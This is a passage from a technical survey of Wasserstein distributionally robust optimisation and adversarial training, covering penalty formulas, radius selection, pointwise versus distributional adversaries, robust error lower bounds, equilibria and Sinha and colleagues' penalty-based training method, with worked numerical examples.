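worst-case risk = (√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖_*)²,

again with labels fixed. Minimising its square root, with the sum of absolute weights as the dual norm, is a known method called the square-root lasso. The worst case in the earlier two-point example, (√5 + √ρ)²/2, has the same shape.

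### When the penalty is only approximate

The formula needs an unbounded data space because the logistic attack moves a little mass very far. Suppose the only data point is x = 1 with label +1, the model's weight is 1 and inputs must lie between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.313 at x = 1 and 0.693 at x = 0. With ε = 0.5, the adversary's best attack moves half the mass to 0, for a risk of 0.503. The formula gives 0.813, which is more than the loss at any permitted input.

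Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, states Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's slope penalty for p = 1 in a form that also covers nonconvex losses. The average loss plus ε times the steepest slope L is always an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and it is exact if the data space is unbounded and the loss approaches slope L far from the data. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for images the penalty gives only an upper bound.

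The formula can also fail when the adversary can change labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recover the classical penalties in the limit where the transport cost of changing a label goes to infinity. Flipping the label of a point with y(w·x) = t raises its logistic loss by exactly t. If the flip has a finite transport cost κ, it raises the loss more per unit of cost than moving the input does when the point is correctly classified and more than κ from the decision boundary. If the data include such a point, the worst-case loss is higher than the formula gives.

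With p = 2 and a smooth loss, Gao approximates the worst-case loss by the average loss plus ε times the root-mean-square size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. The error is at most ħε², where ħ limits how fast the gradient changes. In the two-point example, where the budget was 0.05, the approximation is 2.5 + √0.05 × √5 = 3.0. The true worst case is 3.025, so the error is 0.025, below the maximum of 0.05. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) extends the upper bound to transport costs that are not powers of a distance, by adding penalties on higher derivatives of the loss.

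Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give some of the broadest conditions for an exact match, in a paper that reached a journal in 2026. They write the loss as the p-th power of a function ψ and ask when the worst case equals

( (average loss)^(1/p) + ε × penalty )^p,

which covers both formulas above. A weak form of the Lipschitz condition on ψ, meaning a limit on its slope, makes this expression an upper bound. A further condition, which they call tightness, ensures that some attack comes arbitrarily close to it. Their proof constructs the attack directly and doesn't use the duality theorem.

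For p > 1, the penalty in this expression sits inside a power, and this is usually unavoidable. An exception is quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of the mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of convex regression methods, it is essentially the only one whose worst case equals the ordinary objective plus a separate penalty for all data and all radii.

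### Radii of order 1/√N

The penalty formula suggests a much smaller ball. For one fixed model, the average loss over N independent data points typically differs from the true risk by σ/√N, regardless of the data's dimension, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. An adversary with radius ε raises the risk of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖_*, so a radius of about σ/(‖w‖_*√N) covers this error. With 50,000 images, 1/√N is about 0.0045.

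A ball this small is very unlikely to contain P0. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that containing P0 is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. For each model the learner might choose, the ball only needs to contain some distribution on which that model does at least as badly as on P0. This is difficult to ensure because the learner chooses among many models, and the sample may understate the loss of one of them by much more than σ/√N.

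Blanchet and colleagues avoided this by considering the best parameters instead of the risk. Their profile function gives, for any parameters β, the lowest cost of transporting P_N to a distribution under which β would be optimal. They chose the budget so that, for 95% of samples, it is at least this cost for the true best parameters.

Estimating a mean shows why the dimension drops out. For the true mean to be the best fit, the adversary must shift the sample mean onto it. With a squared cost, the adversary minimises the cost by moving every point by the same amount, so the required radius is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. For a single quantity with standard deviation 1 and 10,000 data points, this radius is below 1.96/√10,000 ≈ 0.02 for 95% of samples.

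Their general theorem lets N grow while d stays fixed, so it gives no guarantee for any particular sample size. For the square-root lasso they also allow d to grow and, under regularity conditions, recommend

ε = π/(π − 2) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2d)/√N

at confidence 1 − α, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 3,072 inputs, 50,000 data points and 95% confidence, this is 0.053. The dimension enters only through a logarithm.

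Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, kept the radius fixed because they expected future data to come from a shifted distribution. In their example, the data are uniform between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a very large loss, say 100, from 1 upwards. ERM always picks the second. An adversary with p = 1 and a radius of only 0.005 can move the top tenth of the distribution up to 1, at an average transport cost of 0.1²/2, which raises the second model's risk to 10.

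The theorem bounds how far the learned model's worst-case risk around P0 exceeds the lowest achievable. For p = 1, the bound falls as 1/√N whatever the radius. For p > 1, it contains a term proportional to 1/(ε^(p−1)√N), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. This term appears because the optimal multiplier γ can be as high as L/ε^(p−1), and the proof has to control the penalised loss at every γ up to that level. The theorem therefore suits a fixed shift better than a ball that shrinks as data accumulate.

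The first finite-sample guarantees for shrinking balls were for linear models. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved one with a radius of order 1/√N. Gao extended this to general losses, proving that with high probability the true risk of every model in the class is at most its worst-case risk plus a remainder of order 1/N, up to logarithms. Gao first shows that a single model's sampling error is at most a constant times 1/√N times the slope of its loss. The adversary's effect is proportional to the same slope, so the same radius can work whether the loss is steep or flat. Covering all the models at once requires a larger radius. In Gao's simplest version, it is about √(k/N) for a model with k parameters, which is 0.25 for 3,072 weights and 50,000 images, before constants and logarithms. A finer analysis removes the dependence on k in some cases.

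Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder. For p = 2 and any radius ε between a multiple of 1/√N and a fixed upper limit, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk with high probability. If ε is well above the minimum, the bound also holds for test data from any distribution within a radius of P0 somewhat smaller than ε.

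Some guarantees require smooth losses, which excludes many neural networks. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, require only continuous losses and allow almost any continuous transport cost. Their guarantee holds when the budget for average transport cost exceeds α/√N, where α is a constant and N is the sample size. With p = 2, the radius is the square root of the budget, so the smallest allowed radius shrinks only as N^(−1/4).

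The constant can also be very large. For logistic regression, Le and Malick estimate that it grows exponentially with the product of the size of the data and the size of the weights. If that product is 10 and the weights have norm at least 1, their formula gives an α of about 3 × 10^12, and α/√N falls below 1 only at around 10^25 data points. They list the constants among the limitations of their work. The theorem shows how the budget should scale with N but doesn't give a usable value.

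Birrell and Shen returned to a fixed budget in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (March 2026), motivated by adversarial training. Their transport costs are zero when an input moves within a small distance and positive beyond it. They compare the lowest worst-case risk the learner can achieve on the sample with the lowest it can achieve around P0. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the first exceeds the second by more than a complexity term plus t is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same bound holds in the other direction. With N = 50,000 data points and t = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00005. Under suitable conditions, the complexity term shrinks to zero as N grows. They prove a similar result, for classification only, when the adversary can also reweight the data.

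The six results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Data | Loss | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | fixed dimension, N → ∞ | convex in the parameters | shrinks as 1/√N |
| Lee and Raginsky | bounded | bounded, limited slope | fixed |
| Gao | Gaussian-like tails for p = 1, stricter for p = 2 | limited slope for p = 1, smooth for p = 2 | shrinks as 1/√N |
| Azizian and colleagues | closed, bounded and convex space | twice differentiable, gradient not zero on average | from order 1/√N up to a constant |
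| Le and Malick | closed and bounded space | continuous, kinks allowed | budget above order 1/√N |
| Birrell and Shen | inputs in a convex set | bounded, limited slope in the input | fixed |

All but the first also limit the complexity of the class of models. The guarantee from a ball that contains P0 did not need this limit, so the later papers replaced a condition on the radius with a condition on the models.

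### Too much caution, and choosing ε in practice

Gao warns that with too large a radius, transport balls lead to the same excessive caution as classical robust optimisation. In logistic regression with two equally common labels, for example, moving the weights away from zero lowers the average loss by at most a quarter of the distance between the two class means per unit of ‖w‖_*, while the penalty rises by ε per unit. Once ε reaches a quarter of that distance, the best weights are all zero, and the model gives both labels a probability of 1/2 whatever the input.

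For pixel values between 0 and 1, the class means differ by at most 1 in any pixel. If distance is measured as the largest change to any pixel, a learner who minimises the penalised loss with ε = 0.25 therefore always ends up with a useless model. The noise calculation gave a required radius of 0.94.

More generally, Azizian and colleagues define a critical radius, beyond which the adversary can move all of P0 to where some model's loss is highest. That model's worst-case risk is then its maximum loss, whatever the data. In the earlier example, with points at 0, 2 and 6 and errors from 9 upwards, moving every point to 9 takes an average distance of (9 + 7 + 3)/3 ≈ 6.3. With p = 1, the worst-case error rate is 100% from that radius on.

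Below the critical level, Le and Malick bound how pessimistic the worst-case risk can be. When the cost is the p-th power of a distance and the slope of the loss is at most L, the worst-case risk exceeds the true risk by at most L(ρ + α/√N)^(1/p), again with high probability. A small budget therefore adds limited pessimism, at least once N is large enough to make α/√N small.

Because the theorems leave the constants unknown or very large, practitioners usually choose ε by cross-validation, as Gao notes. They divide the data into parts, train with each candidate radius on all but one part in turn, and keep the radius with the lowest average loss on the parts left out. Blanchet and colleagues found that their own rule for the square-root lasso performed similarly to cross-validation on simulated and real data, without repeated training.

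Cross-validation measures ordinary loss on data from the same source as the training set, so it finds a radius suited to sampling error. It does not show how far an attacker would move an image. To guard against an attacker, the learner has to choose ε based on an assumption about what the attacker can do, and this ε does not shrink as the learner collects more data.

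## 2017: attacking each point separately is a special case

Until 2017, most work on transport balls dealt with linear models and planning problems, while researchers who trained neural networks against attacks used the pointwise adversary. That year, Staib and Jegelka connected the two in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They considered adversaries that cannot change labels, and proved that for any fixed model and any order p, a distributional adversary with radius ε can raise the risk at least as high as a pointwise adversary that can move each input by up to ε. At p = ∞, both can raise the risk equally high.

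### The proof

Let T(x, y) be the highest-loss input within distance ε of x, which is the one a pointwise adversary would choose. Replacing every x with T(x, y) gives a distribution P.

1. The risk under P is the pointwise adversary's risk, because P consists of exactly the inputs that this adversary chose.
2. Sending each x to T(x, y) is a transport plan from P0 to P. No mass moves further than ε, so the average of d^p is at most ε^p.
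3. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest plan, so W_p(P, P0) is at most ε.
4. P is therefore in the transport ball, and the worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad as P.

For p = ∞ the converse also holds. If W_∞(P, P0) ≤ ε, some transport plan moves P0 to P without moving any mass further than ε. Mass from x therefore lands where the loss is at most the highest loss within ε of x, so the risk under P cannot exceed the risk under the pointwise adversary.

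Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, pointed out a gap in the proof, which assumes that a worst input always exists and that a single measurable rule can pick it for every x. These assumptions can fail for a continuous distribution. With finitely many data points, the proof needs only inputs arbitrarily close to the worst, so the gap doesn't arise. Pydi and Jog closed it by letting the pointwise adversary choose at random among nearby inputs. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) deals with a related problem. The set of inputs from which an attacker can reach the error region may be so irregular that standard (Borel) probability theory leaves its probability undefined. In Euclidean space, using the slightly larger class of Lebesgue measurable sets avoids this.

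One can also keep the budget and change the ground cost. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses a cost of zero for moves of up to ε and infinity for longer moves or a change of label. The equality then follows almost directly from the duality theorem. For every γ > 0, the penalised loss at a data point is the highest loss within ε of it. Since γρ can be made arbitrarily small, the worst-case risk equals the pointwise risk for any budget ρ. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe this as the most popular choice of cost for such models.

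### How much a shared budget adds

In the earlier two-point example with a squared loss, a pointwise adversary has to move both points equally far, which gives a risk of 2.972 instead of the 3.025 that a shared budget allows.

The gap can be much wider for classification error. Suppose a model correctly classifies four data points, each with mass 1/4, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 from the decision boundary. Points on the boundary count as errors, and ε = 0.2. A pointwise adversary can make only the first two points reach the boundary, so the error rate is 50%.

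With p = 1 the budget is 0.2. Moving the three nearest points to the boundary uses (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15. The remaining 0.05 moves 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 of mass from the fourth point, a quarter of that point's mass, so the error rate is 0.75 + 0.0625 = 81.25%. With p = 2 the budget is 0.04, and moving the first three points uses (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/4 = 0.035. Moving mass from the fourth point now uses 0.64 per unit, so the remaining 0.005 moves about 0.0078 of mass, and the error rate is 75.8%.

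| Order p | Points moved whole | Point moved in part | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 25% of the point at 0.8 | 81.25% |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.1% of the point at 0.8 | 75.8% |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.2 | 58% of the point at 0.3 | 64.5% |
| 10 | 0.1, 0.2 | 5.2% of the point at 0.3 | 51.3% |
| ∞ (pointwise) | 0.1, 0.2 | none | 50% |

Gao and Kleywegt had already noticed that this kind of attack is greedy. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) identified it as a fractional knapsack problem. The best way to fill a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods is to take those with the highest value per unit of weight first. Here each unit of mass moved into the error region adds the same amount to the error rate, its weight is the distance it moves, raised to the power p, and the capacity is ε^p. The adversary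 therefore moves the points nearest the error region first, and moves only as much of the last point's mass as the remaining capacity allows.

The rule is easy to apply once the distances are known. But they are hard to compute exactly for a neural network, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, so the attacks of the 2020s have to estimate them.

When there are many points, an adversary who must move each one whole can raise the expected loss almost as much as one who can split them. For a loss with slope at most L, Staib and Jegelka show that the shortfall is at most LD/n, where D is the furthest that any point moves and n is the number of points. Classification error jumps at the boundary, so their bound does not cover it, but by the knapsack rule the shortfall is at most the mass of one point. In the example, the shortfall at p = 1 is 0.0625,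 and the bound is 0.25.

Giving two adversaries the same ε does not make them equally strong in practice. The pointwise attack in the example has an average transport cost of 0.075 at p = 1, so an order-1 adversary could force the same 50% error with a radius of 0.075 instead of 0.2. At p = 2, a radius of about 0.112 would be enough.

### What the learner does differently

Suppose two classifiers both get all four training points right, but the shortest move that would cause an error is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A pointwise adversary with ε = 0.01 cannot cause an error in either, so a learner who considers only this adversary has no reason to prefer one classifier to the other. An order-1 adversary with the same radius can move 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the mass into error for the first classifier and 5% for the second.

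Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved the general version for finite data sets. If the radius is small enough, the worst-case error rate at p = 1 is the clean error rate plus ε/η, where the margin η is the shortest distance a correctly classified point must move to become misclassified. The learner therefore picks a classifier with the fewest training errors and, among those, the one with the largest margin. Minimising the pointwise risk with a small ε guarantees only a margin of at least ε. To get the largest margin this way, the learner would have to set ε close to a value it doesn't know in advance.

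At larger radii, the best classifier depends on more than the nearest point. If the lowest achievable worst-case error rate is s, the best classifier maximises the average distance to error over the share s of the mass closest to an error. This average is known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk. In the four-point example with p = 1, the closest 81.25% of the mass is on average 0.246 from an error, and 0.8125 × 0.246 ≈ 0.2, which is the budget.

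For linear classifiers with p = 1, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turned the whole problem into minimising

average of min(1, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))) + ε‖w‖_*.

The first term is the ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1. The worst-case hinge loss has the same penalty but no cap, so a single mislabelled point far on the wrong side can dominate training. In the paper's experiments, mislabelled points did less harm when training used the capped loss. The cap makes the problem nonconvex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum.

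### Training with a stored budget for each example

To train a neural network against a distributional adversary, Staib and Jegelka ignored the splitting of points and let the adversary choose a new input x̃_i for each of the n examples, subject to

(1/n) Σ ‖x̃_i − x_i‖^p ≤ ε^p.

This limits a mixed norm. One norm measures how far each image moves, for instance by its largest pixel change, and an ℓp norm then combines the n distances into one number.

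A simpler approach would replace the limit with a penalty on transport cost, which splits the problem into a separate maximisation for each example. With squared Euclidean distance, this gives the method that Sinha and colleagues proposed in the same year. Staib and Jegelka objected that no formula gives the penalty weight corresponding to a chosen ε. They also objected that when distance is measured by the largest pixel change, the gradient of the penalty usually involves only one pixel, so a few gradient steps would change only a few pixels, whereas the worst attack changes all of them.

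They kept the limit and stored one number per example, its current budget ε_i, which starts at ε. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples and combine their stored budgets into a limit for the batch.
2. Search for the most damaging joint change to the batch within that limit.
3. Store the distance each example moved as its new budget.
4. Update the model using the altered examples.

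The altered images need no storage, and budget passes between examples whenever they fall in the same batch.

The one-step version replaces the loss with its linear approximation, as FGSM does. If a_i is the steepness of the loss at example i, measured in the dual norm, moving that example by ε_i gains about a_i·ε_i. The best division of the budget is then

ε_i proportional to a_i^(1/(p−1)).

Suppose two examples each have a budget of 0.1, and the loss is three times as steep at the second. With p = 2, the second example's budget becomes three times the first's, at about 0.134 and 0.045. With p = 7 the ratio is 3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2, and as p grows it approaches 1, the equal split of the pointwise rule. As p falls towards 1, the whole budget goes to the steepest example, though the algorithm requires p > 1.

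### An awkward result on MNIST

Staib and Jegelka trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with a radius of 0.1, measured by the largest pixel change, and mostly with p = 2. They then attacked the test images with iterated FGSM, a pointwise attack that takes 15 small steps, at limits from 0 to 0.2.

Ordinary training did worst. Their one-step method was competitive with Sinha and colleagues' method, and their slower version, which takes several steps per batch, beat both. But plain FGSM training, which moves every example by the same amount, matched the slower version, and training on iterated FGSM attacks gave the lowest error. Iterated pointwise training also came first when they repeated the test with attacks limited in Euclidean distance.

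They suggest two explanations. Their algorithms may not find the worst distribution, so the network trains against a weaker adversary than the theory assumes. Or protecting the network against the stronger adversary may increase its loss under pointwise attack.

The second explanation would hold even with perfect optimisation. By the theorem, a model's distributional risk is at least as high as its pointwise risk, but the model with the lowest distributional risk need not have the lowest pointwise risk. On the training data, no model has a lower pointwise risk than the one that minimises it exactly, so a pointwise test favours pointwise training. The experiment did not test an attacker who shares a budget across images, so it could not show whether the extra protection existed. According to *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), later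 papers on distributional training also relied on pointwise attacks for their tests.

Other results did match the theory. As p rose from 2 to 7, the stored budgets gathered around 0.1 and the error rates approached those of FGSM training. Smaller batches made training less stable and reduced accuracy on unaltered images, presumably because budget can move only between examples in the same batch.

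Staib and Jegelka also hoped for better robustness on new data. If the true distribution is within ε₁ of the sample, then by the triangle inequality, training with radius ε₁ + ε₂ bounds the risk on the true distribution under pointwise attacks of size ε₂. For images, though, the rates of Fournier and Guillin imply that the required ε₁ is usually far too large to be useful.

### Which adversary is realistic?

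The answer depends on what limits the attacker. Kim and Kwon list several demonstrated physical attacks, including stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear. Each attack alters one input and has to stay within the limit for that input. Leaving three stop signs alone doesn't let the attacker put a larger sticker on the fourth. The usual reason for limiting ε, that a person should not notice the change, also applies to each image separately.

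With a finite p, that reason no longer holds. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and distance is the largest change in any pixel, any two images are at most 1 apart. An order-1 adversary with a radius of 0.03 can therefore replace 3% of the images with any others and keep the old labels. At p = 2, the share is 0.09%. If a new image shows something other than what its old label says, a classifier that recognises it correctly still counts as wrong.

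Modelling a distributional adversary is useful because some inputs are much easier to attack than others. Bai and colleagues describe an attacker who changes images near the decision boundary only slightly, which leaves more of the total allowed change for images further away. This model suits someone who submits thousands of forged documents and has limited time to work on them. It also suits unintended changes. Suppose a hospital replaces one of its scanners, so that 1% of its images shift by 0.5 and the rest stay the same. The order-1 distance is only 0.005, but a pointwise limit would have to be 0.5 to cover the change, and it would then allow every image to shift that far.

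The statistical interpretation of the ball also requires a finite p in many cases. Pydi and Jog cite a result that if the data are unbounded, no ball of order ∞ around the sample contains the true distribution, however large its radius.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an adversary who sees the model and each data point with one who sees the model and the whole data distribution. A real attacker may meet inputs one at a time, without knowing what will come next. Such an attacker could still share a budget across inputs, because the duality theorem reduces the coordination to a single number. In the four-point example with p = 1, the best multiplier is γ = 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the attacker only has to move every input that is less than 0.8 from an error, plus one in four of those at exactly 0.8. The attacker could estimate this cutoff from past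 inputs.

The choice of model depends mostly on whether the adversary can change one input less in order to change another more. This isn't possible with a single sticker or photograph, so the pointwise adversary is the better model there. A finite p makes more sense for a campaign with a fixed amount of effort, or for a change in conditions that affects inputs unevenly. A learner who is unsure can use the distributional risk as a safe upper bound, but the MNIST results suggest that this may reduce accuracy somewhat under pointwise attack.

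### The lowest error any classifier can reach

For two equally common classes, Pydi and Jog found the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve against a pointwise adversary. It is

½ × (1 − D_ε),

where D_ε is the smallest share of mass that has to travel further than 2ε when one class is transported onto the other. The transport here is between the two classes, not from clean data to attacked data. If two points with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them, where a classifier can be right about only one.

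Suppose class A has points at 0, 2 and 6, class B has points at 1, 3 and 9, and ε = 0.5. The best plan pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 6 with 9. Only the last pair is more than 1 apart, so D_ε = 1/3 and the lowest possible error rate is 1/3. A classifier can achieve this by assigning points below 7.5 to A and points above 7.5 to B. It misclassifies 1 and 3, but no attack of size 0.5 can make it misclassify the other four points. Without an adversary, a classifier could get all six right.

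Pydi and Jog applied the formula to pairs of classes from real image collections. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the bound remained zero for pixel changes as large as 40/255, which means that any two training images from different classes in a pair differ by more than 80/255 in at least one pixel. A classifier can therefore be perfectly robust to these changes on the training images, so overlap between the classes cannot explain why trained networks fail at much smaller ε. The bound for new images could be higher. When they added strong Gaussian noise around each image, no classifier could get below 25% error at a Euclidean ε of 3.

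They also used such a calculation to show that the gap between the two adversaries survives when the learner responds optimally. Let one class be uniform between 0 and 1 and the other sit entirely at 0. With ε = 3/8, the lowest achievable error is 3/8 against a pointwise adversary. An order-1 adversary can make the classes identical by moving each an average of 1/4, which forces an error of 1/2. (The paper gives the radius as 3/4, but by its own formula a pointwise adversary could then force 1/2 as well.)

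Pydi and Jog extended the formula in 2022 to classes of unequal size, where part of the larger class has no partner. With three or more classes, pairing is not enough, because the adversary may be able to move points from several classes to one place, where only one label can be right. Kim and Kwon build on later work that handles this by transporting all the classes at once. They prove that the robust classifier for two classes with densities on connected regions is unique under a suitable transport cost. They call the underlying model a toy because it allows every possible classifier, not only those a neural network can represent. A positive lower bound applies to neural networks too, but a bound of zero does not guarantee that training will find a robust network.

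### When neither side can gain by changing

Training against an adversary is a zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium consists of a model θ* and a distribution P* such that no other permitted distribution gives θ* a higher risk and no other model has a lower risk under P*. If one exists, the order of play doesn't affect the result, and the robust model θ* also minimises the ordinary risk under the single distribution P*.

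The six-point example has an equilibrium. The adversary moves 0 and 1 to 0.5, moves 2 and 3 to 2.5, and leaves 6 and 9 alone. The learner answers A below 7.5 and B above. The error rate is 1/3, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Pydi and Jog proved that such an equilibrium exists for two classes in Euclidean space when the learner may use any classifier, and in more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint. Pydi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (2022), describes the adversary's half of the equilibrium as the hardest pair of class distributions to tell apart among all those within W_∞ distance ε of the true ones.

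*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the same minimax result to study when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. This holds exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which both labels are equally likely have total probability zero. In the six-point example, these inputs have probability 2/3, and a classifier that sacrifices 0 and 2 does as well as one that sacrifices 1 and 3.

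Shafiee and colleagues give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium for general losses and transport costs. The main one is that the set of possible parameters is convex and the loss is convex in the parameters. The loss must also grow more slowly with the data than the p-th power of distance, which excludes a squared loss with a squared cost on unbounded data. Other conditions ensure that the ball is compact and that the best parameters stay bounded. The conditions don't require convexity in the data, because mixing two attacks gives exactly the average of their risks. Convexity in the parameters matters because without it, averaging two models' parameters can give a higher risk than the average of their risks.

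The equilibrium distribution has to be hard for every model in the class, while an attack on one particular model only has to be hard for that model. Shafiee and colleagues computed both for an image classification task. Images from the attack on the learner's equilibrium model fooled only the algorithm, but those from the adversary's equilibrium strategy could also fool people.

Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) therefore also considers a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the learner commits to a model and the adversary replies after seeing it. For the paper's variant of DRO, such an equilibrium exists without convexity if the parameter set is compact and the loss satisfies a regularity condition. This order of play also matches an attack on a model that is already in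 use.

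## 2017 to 2018: training against an adversary who pays for movement

Staib and Jegelka kept the adversary's budget, so they had to store a share of it for every example. In the same year, Sinha and colleagues gave up the budget. They choose the price γ before training and keep it fixed, which turns the learner's problem into

minimise over θ the average, over data points z_i, of max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, z_i) }.

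The objective averages the penalised loss φ_γ(θ; z_i) over the data points. Because the search at each point is separate, the learner can process a few points at a time, as in ordinary training.

### The training loop

Each step of training has three parts:

1. Draw a data point (x0, y0).
2. Starting at x0, take several gradient steps uphill on ℓ(θ; (x, y0)) − γ·c(x, x0), and call the end point x̂. Most of the paper's experiments use 15 steps.
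3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ at (x̂, y0), and update θ with it.

PGD projects a point back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. This method instead limits how far the point moves with a transport cost that rises with distance, so it needs no such region.

The update treats x̂ as fixed, although x̂ depends on θ. This is valid when x̂ is the exact, unique maximiser of the penalised loss, because a small shift in x̂ then changes that loss by a negligible amount. The transport penalty doesn't involve θ, so the gradient of the penalised loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at x̂. The procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

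### Why a high price makes the search easy

The search is easy if the charge curves more sharply than the loss. Suppose that moving the input a distance r changes the loss's gradient by at most Lr, so that L bounds the loss's curvature. Sinha and colleagues assume that the cost is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least 1 in every direction, as half the squared distance does. The loss minus γ times this cost then has a curvature of at most L − γ in every direction.

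If γ is greater than L, this number is negative and the function is strongly concave, so it has exactly one peak. Each gradient step reduces the distance to that peak by at least a constant factor. The full squared distance has curvature 2, so for that cost γ > L/2 is enough.

The earlier example, with data at 1 and 3, a loss of z²/2 and a cost of (z − z0)², has L = 1. Its threshold is therefore 1/2, and above it a point at z0 moves by z0/(2γ − 1):

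| Price γ | Points move to | Average cost | Steps to get ten times closer to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.1 and 3.3 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 and 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 and 18 | 125 | 25 |
| 0.51 | 51 and 153 | 12,500 | 232 |

The last column holds for any loss whose curvature lies between −1 and 1. With a step size of 1/(2γ + 1), each gradient step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most 2/(2γ + 1), which approaches 1 as γ falls to 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the function in the example is a straight line with no peak.

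### The budget is an outcome

The average transport cost of the adversary's moves is the realised budget, ρ̂. The learner can measure ρ̂ but cannot set it in advance, because it depends on the data and the model as well as on γ. In the table, γ = 1 gives a budget of 5. If training halved the loss everywhere, to z²/4, each point would move by a third of its value at the same γ, and the budget would fall to about 0.56.

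A fixed γ can therefore produce a strong adversary early in training and a weak one later. To prepare for a particular attacker, a learner must train with several values of γ and measure the budget that each one produces. To compare their method with others, Sinha and colleagues first trained their model, measured its budget ρ̂, and then gave the competing methods a pointwise radius of √ρ̂.

They also prove that, above the threshold price, ρ̂ on the training data is close to the average cost at the same price over the whole clean distribution. For a model with d parameters and n data points, the gap shrinks as √(d/n).

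### The convergence theorem

Let F(θ) be the average penalised loss, and suppose that every search ends within τ of the highest value. The 2020 revision of the paper shows that, for γ > L, a suitable step size and a large enough number of steps T,

average of ‖∇F‖² over the T steps ≤ 4σ√(MΔ/T) + 4K²τ/(γ − L).

Here Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, and σ² bounds the variance of the gradients from single data points. K bounds how fast the loss gradient with respect to θ changes as the data point moves, and M bounds how fast the gradient of F changes with θ. M contains a term proportional to 1/(γ − L), because when γ is close to L, a small change in the model can move the worst-case point far.

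The part of the bound containing T falls as 1/√T, the standard rate for training a nonconvex model without an adversary. The part containing τ does not shrink with more training, so an inaccurate search leaves a permanent error. A small gradient doesn't guarantee the best model, since training can level off at a poor local minimum. If the loss is convex in θ, the learner can find the best parameters, again at a rate of 1/√T.

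### Smooth networks and a hardness result

L is finite only if the network is smooth. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs, u. The most common choice, the ReLU, returns max(0, u). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so no finite L limits the curvature. Sinha and colleagues recommend the exponential linear unit (ELU), which returns u for positive u and e^u − 1 for negative u, because its slope rises gradually to 1 as u approaches 0 from below and stays at 1 for positive u.

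They support this advice with a hardness result, which they credit largely to earlier work by Katz and colleagues. Finding the most damaging change to an input within a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a class of logical puzzles known to be hard, in the weights of a network, so that any algorithm that could always find the highest loss in the box could also solve the puzzles.

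The lemma supports a weaker conclusion than the one the paper draws from it. It covers the pointwise adversary's problem, which is the penalised search with γ = 0 and inputs confined to the box, and it doesn't rule out the search being easy at a larger γ. It also concerns specially built networks, not typical trained ones. Smooth activations help because a large enough γ can then outweigh the curvature, but they don't make the pointwise problem easy.

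How high that is depends on L, and the 2020 version derives an upper bound on L. The formula for the bound multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If a network uses ELU activations and each layer can at most double a vector's length, the bound is about 222 with three layers and about 4 million with ten.

### A certificate for every budget

By weak duality, the worst-case risk at any budget ρ is at most

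γρ + (average penalised loss at price γ).

Sinha and colleagues use this formula as a certificate of robustness. After training with penalty γ, a learner can compute the average penalised loss once and use it to get an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss for every ρ. The bound is exact on the training data at ρ = ρ̂.

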